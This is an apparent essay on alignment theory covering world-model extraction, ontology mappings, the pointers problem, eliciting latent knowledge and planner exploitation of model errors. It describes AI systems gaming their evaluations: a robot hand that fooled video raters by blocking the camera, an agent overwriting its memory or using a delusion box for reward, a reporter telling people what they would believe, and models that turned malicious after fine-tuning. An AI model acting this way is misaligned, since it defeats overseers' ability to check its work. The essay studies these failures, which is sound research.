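- For every goal with at most n steps, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve.

A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate can fall below the best agent's. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent plans, has beliefs or satisfies any axioms of rationality.

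An observer can recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often the window latch catches when the robot pushes it. The robot must push the latch ten times, returning to the same position after each attempt. It must also commit to one of two outcomes, that the latch catches at most r times or that it catches more than r times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. Its actions show which outcome it is pursuing.

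If the latch catches with probability 0.8, then it catches more than seven times with probability 0.68, so the best agent bets on more than seven at r = 7. It catches more than eight times with probability only 0.38, so the best agent bets on at most eight at r = 8. The observer can infer from this switch that the latch catches with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

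An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06. Using about four times as many steps (n = 401) halves this bound to 0.03. With n = 1,001, the error is at most 0.06 even for an agent with δ = 0.9, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

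The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. If P is 0.01, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.015, more than P itself, so the agent could act as if the event never happened and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn transitions with very low probability. Safety arguments often depend on those transitions, since an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts is still serious.

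They also tested the method on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with the number of steps at roughly the rate in the formula. This is encouraging for realistic agents, though an environment with 20 states is much simpler than Ada's house.

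No comparable result holds for agents that pursue only one-step goals. Suppose closing the window makes Ada comfortable at the next step with probability 0.9, and leaving it open does so with probability 0.2. A robot whose goal is to make her comfortable at that step closes the window. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all one-step goals, its policy places no useful bounds on any transition probability.

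The method recovers the true dynamics of the environment, up to the error bound, rather than whatever representation the agent uses. Competence guarantees that the two agree closely enough. For an agent with mistaken beliefs, the theorem's premise must instead be that the agent does well according to its own world model. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes. Neither version shows that the agent uses the model to plan, and both take the list of possible states as given. An extracted model that describes Ada's house in the observer's terms may not show how the robot itself divides up the room.

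### What the observer has to know already

Richens and colleagues point out that two existing methods each derive one of the policy, the goal and the world model from the other two. Planning derives the policy from the goal and the world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy (the agent's behaviour) and the world model. Their own method covers the remaining case by recovering the world model from the policy and the goal.

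| Known | Recovered | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and world model | Policy | The planner searches well enough |
| Policy and world model | Goal | The agent is close to optimal; full recovery takes several environments |
| Policy and goal | World model | The agent does well on many multi-step goals |
| Policy alone | Neither | The observer must add assumptions |

Levine uses a medical example to explain why the goal has to be known. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable decides which of them works. The experimenter sets that variable to favour treatment A with probability α and watches the agent as α increases. An optimal agent switches to treatment A when the two treatments have equal expected utility. Suppose treatment A cures a fraction a of the patients it suits, treatment B cures a fraction b of the patients it suits, and neither helps anyone else. If every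 cure counts the same, the agent switches when α × a = (1 − α) × b. From a switch at α = 0.4, the experimenter can then infer that b is two-thirds of a.

The inference works only if the experimenter knows that the agent values every cure equally. An agent that believes the treatments work equally well, but gives a cure by treatment A one and a half times the weight, would also switch at 0.4. The dispute about the window has the same problem, with the chance that Ada is cold in place of the cure rates.

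The example illustrates a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent that keeps making good decisions while the experimenter changes how its environment works. If the utility function is known, the agent's responses determine an approximate causal model, which describes what would happen if somebody intervened. Levine notes that the model covers the variables that influence the utility. An agent that serves Ada might therefore reveal a lot about the heating and nothing about the neighbour's garden.

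In practice, the condition that the agent's goal is known is harder to meet than it looks. *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes an agent's own goals from its design objective, which is what its makers selected it to do well. Engineers know the reward they used in training and may know the instruction they typed, but the agent's own goal may differ from both. Richens and colleagues can treat the instruction as the goal because they assume that the agent achieves whatever it is told to achieve. The care robot in Ada's house may have been trained on one task and accept no instructions. An observer can't give such a robot a series of either-or goals, so the proof gives no way to extract its model.

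### What joint training does to the parts

Inspecting the agent's internals might avoid these ambiguities if the goal and the world model are separate parts. How separate they are depends on how the engineers trained them. In joint training, the algorithm adjusts every part of the system to improve a single measure of success. When the robot earns too little reward, the algorithm changes the parameters of both the planner and the world model in whatever direction would have earned more.

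The distinctions in the world model then carry information about the goal. A neutral model of the house would record the temperature in degrees. A model trained jointly on Ada's comfort can be simpler, recording only "too cold", "fine" and "too warm", with the boundaries at the temperatures where Ada complains. Those boundaries are facts about her preferences. Someone who later reads the goal, "keep the room fine", will find it simple because the world model already specifies which temperatures count as "fine".

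The planner absorbs information about the goal in the form of habits. If opening the window at night never earned reward, the planner can stop considering it, which saves computation. The habit persists after engineers change the goal. Suppose Ada moves out and Ben, who likes to sleep in the cold, moves in. The new goal is to serve Ben, and the world model correctly predicts that he would enjoy the open window, but the planner never considers opening it. An inspector could therefore approve both the goal and the world model and still be surprised by what the robot does.

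This also makes it harder to recognise a goal by inspection. Levine describes a tradition in neuroscience that writes a goal as a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. For example, a creature whose distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds the cold surprising and puts on a coat. Any bounded utility function on observations can take this form, because it equals the logarithm of such a distribution plus a constant. An inspector who finds a distribution inside the robot concentrated on "Ada is comfortable" cannot tell from its form whether it is a forecast or a target. The inspector would have to see what happens when Ada shivers. A forecast should change, while a target should stay the same and lead the robot to act.

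Researchers can look for a world model inside an agent using a probe, a simple function that reads some quantity, such as the temperature, off a network's internal values. Levine warns that a successful probe shows only that those values correlate with the quantity. To show that the network uses the quantity, researchers overwrite the relevant values with those from another situation and check whether the behaviour changes. Richens and colleagues add that a researcher who trains a probe usually supplies the list of states to look for, so it can be unclear whether the world model was in the agent or partly in the probe.

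An agent's design also doesn't settle whether the agent can be divided into a goal and a world model. *AGI safety from first principles* predicts that an agent trained without an explicit world model would end up planning with an implicit one. It also predicts that the model in an explicitly model-based agent would be so abstract that the architecture would reveal very little about how the agent thinks. These predictions are not experimental results, but they fit the way joint training works.

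### Models that predict only value

Some engineers have deliberately left things out of the world model. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, plans with a learned model that predicts rewards, the value of positions and promising moves, but doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like. Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a general account of such models in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

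Let v be a function that gives each state a value, namely the future reward an agent can expect from there. A planner typically improves its estimates by computing

reward now + γ × expected v of the next state,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value-equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same result for this sum in every state. The planner can then use either. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions. With enough of them, only the true model of the environment is left.

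An agent that has only ever served one person sits at the other end of that range. Suppose the probabilities in Ada's house are these:

- with the window closed, Ada is comfortable with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.3
- with the window open, Ada is comfortable with probability 0.4 and Ben with probability 0.9

The robot's model has the right numbers for Ada, but it always gives Ben a probability of 0.9. While the goal is Ada's comfort, no test of the robot's decisions or predicted values would reveal this error, because the true model and the robot's model both give closing the window a value of 0.9 and leaving it open a value of 0.4.

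Now the engineers change the goal to making both people comfortable at once. If the two chances are independent, closing the window actually succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and leaving it open succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The robot's model gives probabilities of 0.81 and 0.36, so the robot closes the window. The new goal is better than the old one and the planner works perfectly, but the robot makes the wrong choice because its world model was accurate only for the goal it was trained on.

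Grimm's result and the theorem of Richens and colleagues both indicate that an agent competent at many different goals must have an accurate model of its environment, which could in principle be reused for a new goal. An agent with only one goal can succeed even if its model has large gaps. Engineers who want to change the goal later therefore have a reason to train the world model on general prediction or on a wide range of goals, even though the first task doesn't require it.

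### Whether modular systems can compete

If dividing a trained agent is so difficult, engineers could keep the parts separate throughout training. Skeptics usually argue that such systems would be too inefficient to compete. A world model that must serve every possible goal has to keep distinctions the current goal never uses, and a planner without habits has to work everything out again each time. Parts that have adapted to each other should also work better together than parts developed separately. Levine illustrates the economic version of this worry with a trading program that outperforms human traders, although its makers can't explain why it makes money. Firms that refuse to delegate to such programs lose out to firms that do.

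Richens and colleagues, however, argue that their theorem removes a main reason for avoiding explicit world models. Engineers have liked model-free training because learning a model of the world is hard. If every sufficiently general agent has to learn one anyway, model-free training doesn't avoid that work. An explicit model also lets designers train with less data, apply formal planning methods and reuse what the agent has learned on a new task. Customers may value some of this for commercial reasons, since a company with a thousand different tasks would rather maintain one world model than a separate agent for each task.

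The theorem doesn't cover how much computation the system needs to run, so Beren's objection that full planning takes too much still applies. Separation looks most competitive where goals change often and there is time to think, as in planning a week of care for Ada. It looks least competitive where one fixed goal calls for fast reactions, as in catching her when she falls. A single robot may need both, and its designers would then have to make a separate safety argument for the fast part.

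### Language models as a predictor and a persona

Current AI assistants might already seem to be divided into a goal and a world model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes an assistant as a text predictor that simulates a character. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict how texts continue and to simulate the many people and fictional characters in its data. In post-training, its makers train it further to respond as a helpful assistant, and this training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Much of the system's behaviour then follows from the Assistant's traits.

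One might identify the predictor with the world model and the Assistant with the goal. Marks and colleagues write that if the account were complete, aligning an AI assistant would reduce to ensuring that the Assistant character has safe intentions. This has the form of a factored safety argument, with a well-understood character in place of a written goal.

But the Assistant has beliefs as well as goals, and those beliefs can differ from what the predictor has learned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may be mistaken too. Anyone checking whether an AI assistant's world model is accurate therefore has to examine both the Assistant's beliefs and what the predictor has learned.

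Training can also change the character's beliefs unintentionally. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. They explain that a person who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the model adjusted the whole character. They give a similar explanation for a more worrying result, in which models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks went on to express a desire to harm people. Malice is one reason somebody might write such code. The same training examples did not have this effect when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code.

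On this account, the predictor infers the Assistant's goal much as it would infer the century any character lives in, so the goal is stored within the world model. This differs from Hibbard's design, where a fixed procedure computes the utility function from a learned model, because here every new training example could be evidence about the Assistant's goal.

The factored argument also depends on the predictor having no goals of its own, and Marks and colleagues describe several views on whether it does. On the "operating system" view, the predictor is a neutral simulation engine and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. On the opposite view, the predictor is like a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, and plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. A "router" view lies between them. For example, a company might train its assistant to keep users engaged, and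 the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement although none of its characters wanted it, and an inspector who examined only the Assistant would miss this.

One of their tests bears directly on whether the predictor is neutral. They wrote a message in which a user offers the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means working out a dice probability, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly disprefers. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it as the user. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants with different tasks and coin assignments, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task. Before post-training, the same model typically stayed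 near 50%.

A good predictor has no reason to favour either side of a fair coin, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have affected predictions about someone else's words. But the model's output is both a forecast and an action. The 88% could mean that the model expects heads or that it is steering the text towards heads. We can't tell which from the number alone, just as we couldn't tell a belief from a utility by looking at the robot's choice about the window.

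Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which view is right. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly continue text as pre-trained ones do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that has strong aims of its own. They expect much larger amounts of post-training to give models more opportunity to acquire goals that belong to no character. They also report that post-training grew substantially during 2025, but in their experience the Assistant's traits predicted behaviour as well as before.

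## What a goal must be able to refer to in the world model

One premise of the factored argument is that the terms of a goal refer, inside the world model, to what people meant by them. Some goals satisfy this premise trivially and others may never satisfy it, depending on what the utility function takes as input.

### Four things a utility function can score

A utility function can score an agent's actions, its observations, its internal states (memory and beliefs) or the states of its environment. These four go by the name of consequential types. "Ada is comfortable" becomes a different goal with each choice:

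- Actions: the robot gets 1 for closing the window. It will close the window in a heatwave too.
- Observations: the robot gets 1 when its camera shows Ada smiling. A photograph in front of the lens is as good as Ada.
- Internal states: the robot gets 1 when its memory contains the belief that Ada is comfortable. It doesn't need the photograph, because it can write the belief into its own memory.
- Environment states: the robot gets 1 when Ada is comfortable, whatever the camera shows and whatever the robot believes.

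An environmental goal is a goal about states of the environment. People often want an agent to have both environmental goals and goals about its own actions. For example, a robot might be meant to keep Ada comfortable, which is an environmental goal, and never lie to her, which is a goal about its own actions.

Here too, we can't tell from the robot's behaviour which goal it has. A robot that refuses to use the photograph might still have a goal about observations that gives a very low score to seeing its own gripper hold up a photograph.

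Goals about actions and observations always have something to refer to, because the robot's motors and sensors stay the same however much its world model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers this solution but finds it unsatisfactory, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers want in the environment. An agent with a delusion box can get the reward without making those changes. Ada's robot therefore needs an environmental goal, and that goal works only if something in the robot's model corresponds to Ada's comfort.

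### Translating between two ontologies

Ada thinks in terms of being cold, having company and getting a decent cup of tea. The robot's model might describe the same evening as a list of air temperatures, skin temperatures and moving bodies. To serve her, the robot needs an ontology mapping φ, which translates histories in its own ontology into histories in hers. The robot's utility for a history w is then the expected value of Ada's utility for the translation:

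U_AI(w) = E[U_H(φ(w))].

U_H is the human's utility function, defined over her ontology. E is the average over φ's possible translations, weighted by their probabilities. Say the robot is certain that the air is at 18°C, Ada's hands are at 27°C and she has pulled a blanket over her knees. φ translates this as "cold" with probability 0.7 and "comfortable" with probability 0.3. If comfortable is worth 1 and cold is worth 0, the history is worth 0.3. A better thermometer wouldn't change that number, because the robot's uncertainty is about what Ada means by "cold".

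Suppose the robot has also worked out Ada's ontology, her utility function and how she makes decisions. It could then plan in three ways, each of which loses something. For example, suppose a faulty gas heater is giving off carbon monoxide and Ada doesn't know.

The robot could do what Ada would do, which is to close the window and light the heater. But this would waste the robot's better predictions and its ability to search through more plans than she can.

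It could instead search for the plan that scores highest under Ada's own model. This can be very useful, since a person who can't solve a hard puzzle can often recognise the solution. But the search still relies on Ada's predictions, so the top plan might be to seal every draught in the room before lighting the heater, which is worse than what she would have done by herself.

The robot could instead predict with its own model and translate the results with φ, in which case it would foresee the poisoning. This method makes full use of the robot's abilities, but it depends entirely on the mapping φ. φ has to translate "a third of her haemoglobin has taken up carbon monoxide" into something like "seriously ill", although Ada has never thought about her haemoglobin. It must also work for histories unlike any that people have seen, because a good planner will consider unusual plans. If the robot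 considers wearing Ada down with small hints until she stops asking for heat, φ has to translate the result as a loss of her independence, or the robot will find nothing wrong with the plan.

Inverse reinforcement learning typically skips the translation by assuming that Ada already thinks in the robot's ontology. A robot that used it would watch Ada light the heater in a closed room and conclude that she doesn't mind carbon monoxide, unless it could explain her choice as a mistake. To explain the mistake, it would need to account for what she knows and how she pictures the room, so it would still need her ontology. Paul Christiano's alternative is to use only predictions of what people would do or say.

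### When the model replaces its basic units

A mapping that has worked for years can also stop working when the system's world model changes. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of programmers who want a system to make diamond. Their physics treats atoms as the basic units, so they label each training example with the number of carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the system's initial world model. When the system learns nuclear physics, its new model has protons, neutrons and electrons as basic objects instead of atoms, so the tool may find no carbon.

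One might expect such a system to stop, since every outcome now looks equally worthless. Soares explains why it might not. Suppose it still gives the old physics a probability of 0.001. It can run a press that makes one tonne of diamond under either theory, or launch an expedition that will find two tonnes if atoms are indivisible and nothing if they aren't. The tool counts no diamond in any nuclear outcome, so:

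- running the press: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- launching the expedition: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

The system launches the expedition, acting entirely on a theory it is 99.9% sure is false. If the tool had recognised nuclei with six protons as carbon, the press would have been worth 1 and the expedition 0.002. People would notice behaviour this strange, but a slightly wrong translation could do more harm because the system would look normal for longer.

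De Blanc calls the event an ontological crisis. The agent has a utility function over the states of its old model and now believes a new one. He looks for a φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. Since both describe the same reality, each should be able to simulate the other. So he pairs φ with a second map, written here as ψ, that runs from the old model to the new, and scores the pair as follows:

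1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Predict the result of an action with the old model, and translate the prediction back with ψ.
3. Compare this with the new model's own prediction for the same action.
4. Do the same in the other direction, from the old model through the new one and back.
5. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.

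The tables T₀ and T₁ hold the old and new models' predictions for an action. Ideally, ψT₀φ is close to T₁, and φT₁ψ is close to T₀. De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best choice of φ and ψ is the pair with the smallest total divergence over all the comparisons.

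He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best φ his program found matches each end with the same end in the old model, and each place next to an end with its old equivalent. It splits the new middle place about evenly between the two old inner places. The agent's new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

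The answer would be more debatable if the goal had been to stand in the third place from the left. In the old corridor, that place was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No place in the new corridor meets both conditions. De Blanc's φ gives a utility of 1 to the place next to the right end and about 0.5 to the middle place, which is still third from the left. Whether this is correct depends on why the designer chose the third place, which can't be determined from the structure of the two models.

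Relying on structure also causes a deeper problem. If the old model treats "content" and "too polite to complain" as two lasting conditions that lead to identical observations whatever the robot does, a φ that swaps them gets the same score as the correct one. After the crisis, the robot could then work to make Ada too polite to complain instead of content.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. Twenty yes-or-no facts about Ada's house give about a million states, and a φ between two models of that size would be a table with about a trillion entries. Even for the corridor, his program got stuck in several inferior solutions, and he kept the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, so it can't handle a robot that gets a new camera. Soares suggests that a system might use its method for inferring models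 to work out what its training labels described, and reattach the labels after each change. He thinks this would need new ideas, especially about models that describe the world at several levels at once, as people do when they think about a ring without thinking about its atoms.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's designers at least know the ontology in which they wrote the goal. A preference-based goal depends on Ada's ontology, which nobody has written down and which may be wrong. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that this is the main conceptual barrier to alignment. His argument has four premises:

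1. People value how the world actually is, as well as how it looks to them. Ada wants her grandson to be happy, and a false belief that he is happy wouldn't satisfy this wish.
2. Most of what they value consists of high-level things such as people and trees. They infer these from what they see and hear, so the things they value are latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities, in their own models of the world.
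3. A latent variable in one model may have no counterpart in another model or in the world.
4. An AI that plans with a person's model will make that person's bad predictions. If it plans with a better model, the inputs to the person's utility function may not exist there.

An AI meant to satisfy people's values therefore needs a rule that determines which things in the world, if any, the latent variables in their world models correspond to. Wentworth makes this argument about an idealised person who reasons perfectly from evidence and always maximises expected utility, so it does not depend on human irrationality.

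Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. They rank a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but they can't object to killings that no picture shows. The AI may therefore learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions don't fit into their models of the world at all. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, couldn't have ranked a proposal for genetic engineering.

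Wentworth's example for the third premise is somebody who wants ghosts to be happy. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, agrees that an AI can often do nothing about such a value if there are no ghosts, but he describes an exception. Suppose people explain their honesty, hard work and refusal to murder relatives by what their ancestors' ghosts would feel. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep these values without the explanation, drop them all, or reconsider them one at a time. They wouldn't trust their own first reaction, so an AI that correctly predicted it would still not know what they valued.

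Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed model of the symptoms might have no single variable for depression. Ada's robot shouldn't then try to convince her that her depression has gone, or go back to her cruder model.

Demski proposes that the AI's estimate of a quantity should track the truth, as judged by the person's beliefs about what tracks it. If the AI only had to match the person's estimate, it could do so by fooling her. Ada might trust an excellent psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is better than she can herself, even though she can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. She could come to trust a robot in the same way, without sharing its ontology. This weakens the fourth premise, because a better model no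 longer has to contain Ada's concept in the form she uses. But it replaces the mapping with a judgement about which models to trust, and Ada could be wrong about that too.

### Concepts that any good model might share

The third premise claims only that a counterpart may be missing, and Wentworth thinks many human concepts have one. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree teaches an observer something about others. An alien or an AI that wanted to predict the world would benefit from noticing this pattern, whatever else it believed. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds more generally that many efficient concepts are features of the world, so different learners will tend to arrive at the same ones. If the hypothesis is true, φ is short and an AI's model already contains most of what φ needs.

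In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gives a probability of perhaps 10–20% to the view, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI systems will use fundamentally alien ontologies in the places that matter. If that view is right, he would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. Such an AI, if told to keep humans around, would preserve whatever matched its own alien concept of "humans", and might replace real people with something else that matched and needed fewer resources.

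Yudkowsky replied that he expects a more gradual difference. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons matter to anyone who predicts the natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about what an agent can do, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. "Easy to understand" is reflective because it depends on effort, and an AI might have nothing like effort. He considers human values reflective too. One commenter answered that anything that has to predict people well will find it useful to represent their values, including the values they would reach after more thought. This is plausible, but it only puts Ada's values into the model as facts about Ada, and the robot would still need a goal that refers to them.

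Concepts also depend on an agent's senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that a system that can't detect colour will have no concept of blue, however good its reasoning is. A designer could probably prevent a system from forming many other concepts by giving it different sensors. A defender of the hypothesis can restrict it to learners with similar access to the world. It then supports safety arguments about agents that can see roughly what people see, but is little help with a trading program that receives only prices.

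### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the robot's model contains what people need to know, they still have to extract it. The Alignment Research Center named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 technical report. In the report's setup, engineers have a network that predicts what its cameras will show. They add a second network, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal activations as input and answers questions in ordinary language. They train the reporter on questions that people can answer.

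Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor's internal values represent. A human simulator answers with what it predicts a person who had seen the camera footage would believe.

The bedroom camera shows a shape under Ada's blankets. The predictor has also processed the sound of the front door, and its internal values represent an empty bed with two pillows in it. Ben, watching the footage, asks whether Ada is in bed. The direct translator answers no, while the human simulator answers yes because Ben would conclude that from the picture. The two disagree only when people are mistaken, and those are the cases in which people need the reporter.

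Training won't reliably favour the direct translator. If every label is correct, both reporters get a perfect score. If people label 1,000 examples and get 20 of them wrong, the human simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels and the direct translator with only 980, so training favours the human simulator. Engineers could prefer the simpler reporter, but which one is simpler depends on how much the predictor's ontology differs from Ada's. If the translation is long and the predictor already contains a good model of people, the human simulator could easily be simpler.

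A similar failure occurred in an agent's behaviour in an experiment reported in 2017. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgements of people who watched it on video. The hand sometimes earned approval by moving between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The training rewarded the hand based on what the evaluators believed about the ball, which is also what a human simulator reports.

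### If people could read the whole world model

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues that if people could read and edit an AI's world model, they could align the AI even though its plans and values stayed opaque. They would find the concept they wanted the AI to pursue, then retrain the AI to aim at it. Alternatively, they could discard everything except the world model and train a new planner, the part that makes decisions, on top of it. They might even write the planner by hand.

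According to the post, the world model is probably easier to read than the rest of the AI because every other part has to draw on it, so its concepts need a common format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model, whereas each of the agent's habits could have its own format. The post acknowledges that current language models don't fit this picture well. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If the model had a single store of facts about Rome, the edit should have worked in both directions. The post's author suspects that a unified world model either exists unnoticed or will appear only in more capable systems.

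If people succeeded anyway, this would help most with the premise about reference, because they could look up what "Ada" and "comfortable" refer to in the world model. They would still have to choose an acceptable goal. One commenter on the post was very optimistic about finding chairs in a world model and very pessimistic about finding human values. Another noted that a model may contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and that how engineers train the model affects which concepts it leaves out. If the robot's model has one variable for how warm Ada is and another for how rarely she complains, people could read both and still not know which one they should call comfort.

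The accuracy premise would be only partly secure, since people can spot errors in a model they can read but not errors they share. Retraining the old AI as the planner could leave its old habits in place. A new planner would avoid those habits, but only a simple one written by hand would be easy to check, and it might be too slow. Extracting the model isn't automatically safe either, since training a network purely to predict may, as the post concedes, produce a subsystem with its own aims. So the title claims too much. Reading the model would let people check what a goal refers to instead of guessing, but they would have to check again whenever the model learned.

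### Four interface assumptions

A factored safety argument about an environmental goal needs at least these four things from the world model:

1. The model contains the thing that the goal refers to. This fails if the thing doesn't exist, as with ghosts, or if the model has no place for it. Ben might want the robot to call a doctor whenever Ada looks pale. A robot that senses only heat and sound has no state that corresponds to looking pale, so the instruction refers to nothing.

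2. The designers, or a procedure they trust, can locate it. Soares retells a parable about a program that learned to recognise photographs of tanks hidden among trees. It did very well until people tried it on new pictures. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny one, so the program had learned to recognise brightness. If every labelled example of a comfortable Ada comes from an evening with the lamp on, the word "comfortable" may attach to the lamp, although the model also represents her comfort perfectly well. Locating a particular person raises difficulties of its own.

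3. The term keeps its meaning as the model learns. The diamond maker violates this assumption when it loses track of carbon. The meaning can also fail without any change in physics. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that when people meet something sufficiently new, the way they extend their concepts depends on what they value. Ada wants a visitor every week, and one week her grandson sends a lifelike moving image of himself that can hold a conversation. Whether this counts as a visit depends on what she likes about visits. A robot could have learned exactly how she uses the word today and still get this wrong.

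4. The goal reads the model's present estimate of the world, and not a signal that the agent can alter. The reward-seeking agent with a delusion box violates this assumption. The alternative in Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* is an agent that judges each plan by its current utility function, like the self-scoring agent that Everitt and Hutter describe. The timing of the estimate matters as well. Suppose the robot forecasts that Ada will be comfortable at six o'clock with probability 0.9 if it closes the window, and 0.3 if it leaves the window open and overwrites its memory so that it will be certain she is comfortable. If the goal scores what the robot will believe at six, overwriting the memory is worth 1 and the robot does that. If the goal scores the robot's present forecast, overwriting is worth 0.3 and the robot closes the window. Ada's comfort then depends on the forecast being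 right for whichever plan the planner picks, including plans that nobody has tried.

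## How accurate the world model must be when a planner searches it

The accuracy premise of the factored argument requires a world model that is accurate enough for the planner using it. The robot in Ada's house considers a great many plans and carries out one, so the model's forecast for that plan has to be right. Testing the model on typical plans gives little assurance of this, because the planner doesn't choose a typical plan.

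### When every estimate is close

Let U(p) be the true expected utility of a plan p, and let Û(p) be the utility that the agent estimates with its world model. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every plan. Call the best plan p*. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, p̂. Then:

1. U(p̂) ≥ Û(p̂) − e, because no estimate is more than e too high.
2. Û(p̂) ≥ Û(p*), because p̂ has the highest estimate.
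3. Û(p*) ≥ U(p*) − e, because no estimate is more than e too low.

Together these give U(p̂) ≥ U(p*) − 2e, so the chosen plan's value is within 2e of the best plan's. For example, let e be 0.1. Closing the window is worth 0.90, but the robot estimates 0.80. Lighting the gas heater is worth 0.71, but the robot estimates 0.81. The robot therefore lights the heater, which is worth 0.19 less than closing the window, close to the maximum loss of 0.2. If the planner searches less thoroughly and settles for a plan whose estimate is s below the highest, the loss is at most 2e + s.

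The bound can be used when the world model is a black box, because the proof uses only the size of the model's errors. But e is the maximum error in the estimated utility of a whole plan, and small errors add up over many steps. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and at each step the model's probability for any event is off by at most 0.01. The estimated utility of a 20-step plan can then be off by as much as 0.2, and the planner can lose up to 0.4 in utility.

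### Why a small average error isn't enough

Engineers can rarely check every plan, so they usually measure the world model's average error on a test set. The planner can still make a very bad choice when that average is small. Suppose it searches 1,000,000 plans. The model scores 999,900 of them perfectly, and the best of these is worth 0.9. The other 100 are worthless, but the model scores them at 1.0. The average error is only 100 × 1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001, but the planner picks one of the worthless plans because they have the highest scores, and it gets 0 instead of 0.9.

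Random tests would probably miss the problem. An engineer who checked 1,000 plans at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding a worthless one, and would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The planner is more likely to find one the more plans it searches. If it looks at 100 random plans and takes the one with the highest score, it picks a worthless plan about 1% of the time. With 10,000 plans this rises to 63%, and if it searches every plan it always picks a worthless one. So a better planner can make the agent perform worse even with the same world model.

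Estimates that are too high as often as too low also distort the result. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 0.5, and the planner's estimates follow a bell curve centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.82. Decision analysts call this overestimate of the chosen plan the optimizer's curse. The planner loses nothing here, because all the plans are equally good, but a high estimate for the chosen plan is weak evidence that it is good.

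### Searches that found the errors

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early case in *World Models* (2018, not the 2026 survey of the same title). They used 10,000 games of random play to train a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation and moved it to the real game. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

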